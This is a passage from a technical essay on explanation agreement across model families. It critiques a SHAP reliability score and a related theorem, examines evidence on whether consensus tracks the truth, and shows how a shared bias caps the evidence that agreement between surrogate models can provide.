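Linear models and trees agree much more with models of their own family than with models of other families, but neural networks agree with each other barely more than they do with other families. The paper suggests that this is because their training depends on random starting weights, and concedes that the result doesn't fit neatly with its claim that the family drives disagreement.

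These models learned from data rather than from a common network. Two of them may both predict that a person has a low income, one with 55% probability and the other with 95%. Their explanations can then differ because the models differ, and both explanations can be right. Surrogates of one network all have the same target, so they might disagree less. The study is good evidence that families often use data differently, but its correlations don't estimate how much surrogates of a single network would differ.

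Part of the gap may also come from how the SHAP values were calculated. The paper used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so every comparison between a tree and a linear model also compares two algorithms. When it used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap between the averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The paper attributes this to LIME fitting a linear model to everything, which hides some differences between families. The results don't show which explanation matters more.

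### A perfect correlation, a proof and a score

The paper's central result comes from a controlled experiment on 20 datasets. With the training data held fixed, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on every dataset, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. The paper concludes that model family accounts for the entire gap.

However, XGBoost's default settings use every example and every input for every tree, so changing the random seed has almost no effect, and the two models were probably identical. Logistic regression also reached 1.000 when retrained, as expected for a method with a single best solution. The experiment rules out the seed and the choice of training data as causes of the gap between XGBoost and logistic regression. But comparing a model with its own copy doesn't measure how well different tree models agree, and the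 0.68 from the larger study is a much better guide.

The paper also offers a theorem that if the process behind the data contains an interaction, trees will agree more with each other than with linear models, however large the sample. One step of the proof is that two trees with the same predictions must have the same SHAP values, because SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs. This reasoning isn't specific to trees, so it would also prove that a tree and a linear model with the same predictions have the same SHAP values, which contradicts the next step of the proof.

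If "the same predictions" means only the same yes-or-no decisions, the step fails for pairs of trees as well, because two models can make the same decisions with different probabilities and different SHAP values. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that if all the trees learn the true process and linear models can't, the trees will agree with each other and the linear models will differ. But the trees would then agree because they are right, so their agreement would be good evidence about the process, not spurious consensus.

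The gap can remain even when the process contains no interactions, so the theorem is also wrong on this point. For example, x₁ + 3x₂² has no interactions, but if x₂ is symmetric around zero, trees will rely heavily on x₂ while linear models will give it a weight of about zero.

For individual cases, the paper proposes a reliability score, which averages the correlations between all pairs of models. Above 0.7, an explanation is "likely stable across architectures and can be reported with confidence". Five models form ten pairs. Since four of the models are trees, six pairs contain two trees and four contain a tree and the linear model. If the trees agree perfectly with each other but have a correlation of only 0.3 with the linear model, the score is

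(6 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.3)/10 = 0.72

This passes the threshold even though the two families give very different explanations. Adding more tree models would raise the score further. Averaging only the pairs from different families would give 0.3 and reveal the problem.

The paper tested the score by calculating it from four models and checking whether the fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed in 89% of cases with high scores and 34% of cases with low ones. If each model is held out in turn, the held-out model is a tree four times out of five, so this test mostly measures whether trees agree with other trees. It also measures only stability, and a stable explanation can be wrong.

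### Does agreement track the truth?

Testing this requires data from a known process. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, generated 81 datasets from known formulas with 10 to 30 inputs, up to ten squared terms and up to ten interactions. For each dataset, they took the ten most accurate models they could find, whose accuracies differed by at most three percentage points, and explained them with SHAP and LIME.

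They measured two kinds of correctness. Direction is correct if changing an input moves its attribution the same way as it moves the true outcome. Strength is correct if the attributions rank the inputs by importance in the same order as the true formula does. They then calculated how well the ten models agreed, both in their rankings of the inputs and in their predictions. Across the datasets, agreement had these correlations with correctness:

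| What the models agree on | Explained with | Correlation with correct direction | Correlation with correct strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of inputs | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Ranking of inputs | LIME | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Predictions | SHAP | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Predictions | LIME | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When accurate models ranked the inputs alike, the ranking was usually closer to the truth. This is the best evidence here in favour of looking for consensus. Agreement on ranking was a much weaker guide to whether an input raises or lowers the outcome. That is unsurprising, since a ranking by importance ignores direction, so an analyst who cares about direction should compare it separately across the models.

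Wang and colleagues searched several kinds of boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, but they name no linear or additive models. The families they name can represent curves and interactions, so the study hardly tests what happens when every model lacks the same ability. Ten linear models would have agreed closely on every large dataset, including those with ten interactions, but their agreement would have predicted little about whether they were correct.

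A correlation across datasets also doesn't show how often the models agreed on something false. It could be high even if the models strongly agreed on a wrong ranking for a few datasets, and those are the cases that matter for spurious consensus.

Some of the disagreement arose because, in a third of the datasets, one input was an exact copy of another, so no model could learn from the data which of the two mattered. Wang and colleagues found that correlation between inputs was the main cause of wrong explanations. An analyst who can query a network can avoid this problem by changing one input but not its copy and seeing which one the network uses.

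Averaging the ten models' attributions, instead of checking whether they agreed, significantly improved LIME's ranking of the inputs. The paper's main text reports that averaging also improved SHAP's direction, but the appendix reports a significant decline. Averaging did not remove the worst failures in either account.

### Families that make the same mistake

In the running example, linear models, additive models and one-split trees all give x₂ no effect. Their best fits are the same function, 3x₁, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent pieces of evidence. Lasso regression without a heavy penalty would give almost the same function. So would boosted one-split trees, because a sum of one-split trees is an additive model. The two-level tree is the only family in the earlier table that can represent the interaction the others cannot.

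The names of model families are a poor guide to how different the families are. One-split boosted trees are closer to splines than to deeper trees. Agreement between families is more informative when they can make different mistakes about the property in question, which may be true for one property but not another. For example, additive models can correct linear models' mistakes about curves, but not about interactions.

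Biologists and philosophers have debated the same problem for decades. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended studying a question with several models that each simplify nature differently. If they all lead to the same result, Levins wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that models may agree because of something they have in common, and that it is hard to say what makes them independent.

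Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, offers a more practical standard. A new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. This gives the analyst a way to choose the next family. Suppose all the surrogates agree that x₂ hardly matters:

| Rival explanation of the agreement | What to add |
|---|---|
| The effect of x₂ is curved, and its rises and falls cancel | Additive models with flexible curves |
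| The effect of x₂ reverses when another input changes | Trees with at least two levels, or additive models with terms for pairs |
| A penalty removed x₂ because a correlated input could replace it | Models without the penalty, fitted to independently varied inputs |
| A greedy search overlooked x₂ | Trees from an exhaustive search |

If the new surrogates still give x₂ almost no effect, the analyst can rule out that rival explanation. Otherwise, the earlier consensus was probably spurious. Adding a family that can't rule out any rival explanation helps little, even if it fits the data well.

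### The ceiling that a shared bias sets

Suppose that with probability z, a shared bias makes every family report a property whether or not the network has it. The probability of a consensus when the network lacks the property is then at least z. The probability of a consensus when the network has it can't exceed 1. So

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/z

however many families the analyst adds. If z is 0.2, the ratio is at most 5, which raises even odds to 5/6, or about 83%.

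The running example has such a ceiling. Linear surrogates alone gave a ratio of 4, on the assumption that they are wrong about a quarter of the networks in which x₂ matters. Additive models and one-split trees are wrong about the same networks, so adding them leaves the ratio at 4.

How quickly the evidence reaches the ceiling depends on the families' other errors. Suppose that, apart from the shared bias, each family wrongly reports the property 30% of the time, independently of the others. With k families, the probability of a false consensus is

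z + (1 − z) × 0.3ᵏ

The table shows the probability that the network has the property, given that all k families report it and the prior odds are even. The last column also assumes that each family misses a real property 10% of the time when the shared bias is absent.

| Families | No shared bias | z = 0.2 | z = 0.2, with 10% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| 2 | 92% | 79% | 76% |
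| 3 | 97% | 82% | 78% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 71% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 60% |

When families share a bias, almost all the benefit comes from the first three. Reducing z helps much more than adding further families. If replacing one family with another that usually escapes the bias lowers z from 0.2 to 0.05, the ceiling rises from 83% to 95%.

In the last column, adding more families that agree eventually weakens the evidence. If each family misses a real property 10% of the time, twenty families without a shared bias would all detect it only about 12% of the time. Unanimous agreement among that many families therefore makes the shared bias a more likely explanation.

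Planted controls can help estimate z. If all the families report the property for the same 4 of 20 suitable controls that lack it, 0.2 is a reasonable first estimate of the total false-consensus rate. With so few controls, though, the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

### What disagreement shows

When two families disagree about a network, at least one of them misrepresents it, provided that the analyst compares the same quantity on the same inputs. The disagreement doesn't reveal which one. Linear surrogates and trees with three leaves disagree about interactions in both of these networks:

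| Network | Linear surrogates | Three-leaf trees |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂, inputs between 0 and 1 | No interaction (100% of variance explained) | Interaction (59%) |
| 3x₁ + x₁x₂, inputs of ±1 | No interaction (90%) | Interaction (95%) |

The linear surrogates are right about x₁ + x₂, and the trees are right that 3x₁ + x₁x₂ contains an interaction. The two families disagree in the same way in both cases, so the analyst can't use the disagreement to work out which network is which. The fidelity scores help here, since the better-fitting family is right each time. They would not help if both families fitted equally well, or if the disagreement were about something that can't be determined from outputs, such as which of the two transcoder designs found Gemma's real circuit.

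An analyst who extends the consensus rule across families, accepting only what every family supports, can discard true findings. In the running example, only the two-level trees show that x₂ changes the output. Linear models, additive models and one-split trees all miss this effect, so requiring unanimity would reject the one correct account. Any other family that can't represent interactions would miss it too.

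A model family should count only on questions where its models could give either result. Linear models always imply that there are no interactions, so they should not count as evidence on whether interactions exist. Good three-leaf trees should not count either, because their shape produces interactions of its own. Four-leaf trees and additive models with optional pairwise terms can fit the data with or without interactions.

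Restricting the vote may leave only one or two families, and for some properties none. The analyst then has less agreement to report, but disagreement between families still shows where to test the network directly. In the running example, the families differ on whether the effect of x₂ depends on x₁, and four queries to the network are enough to determine this.
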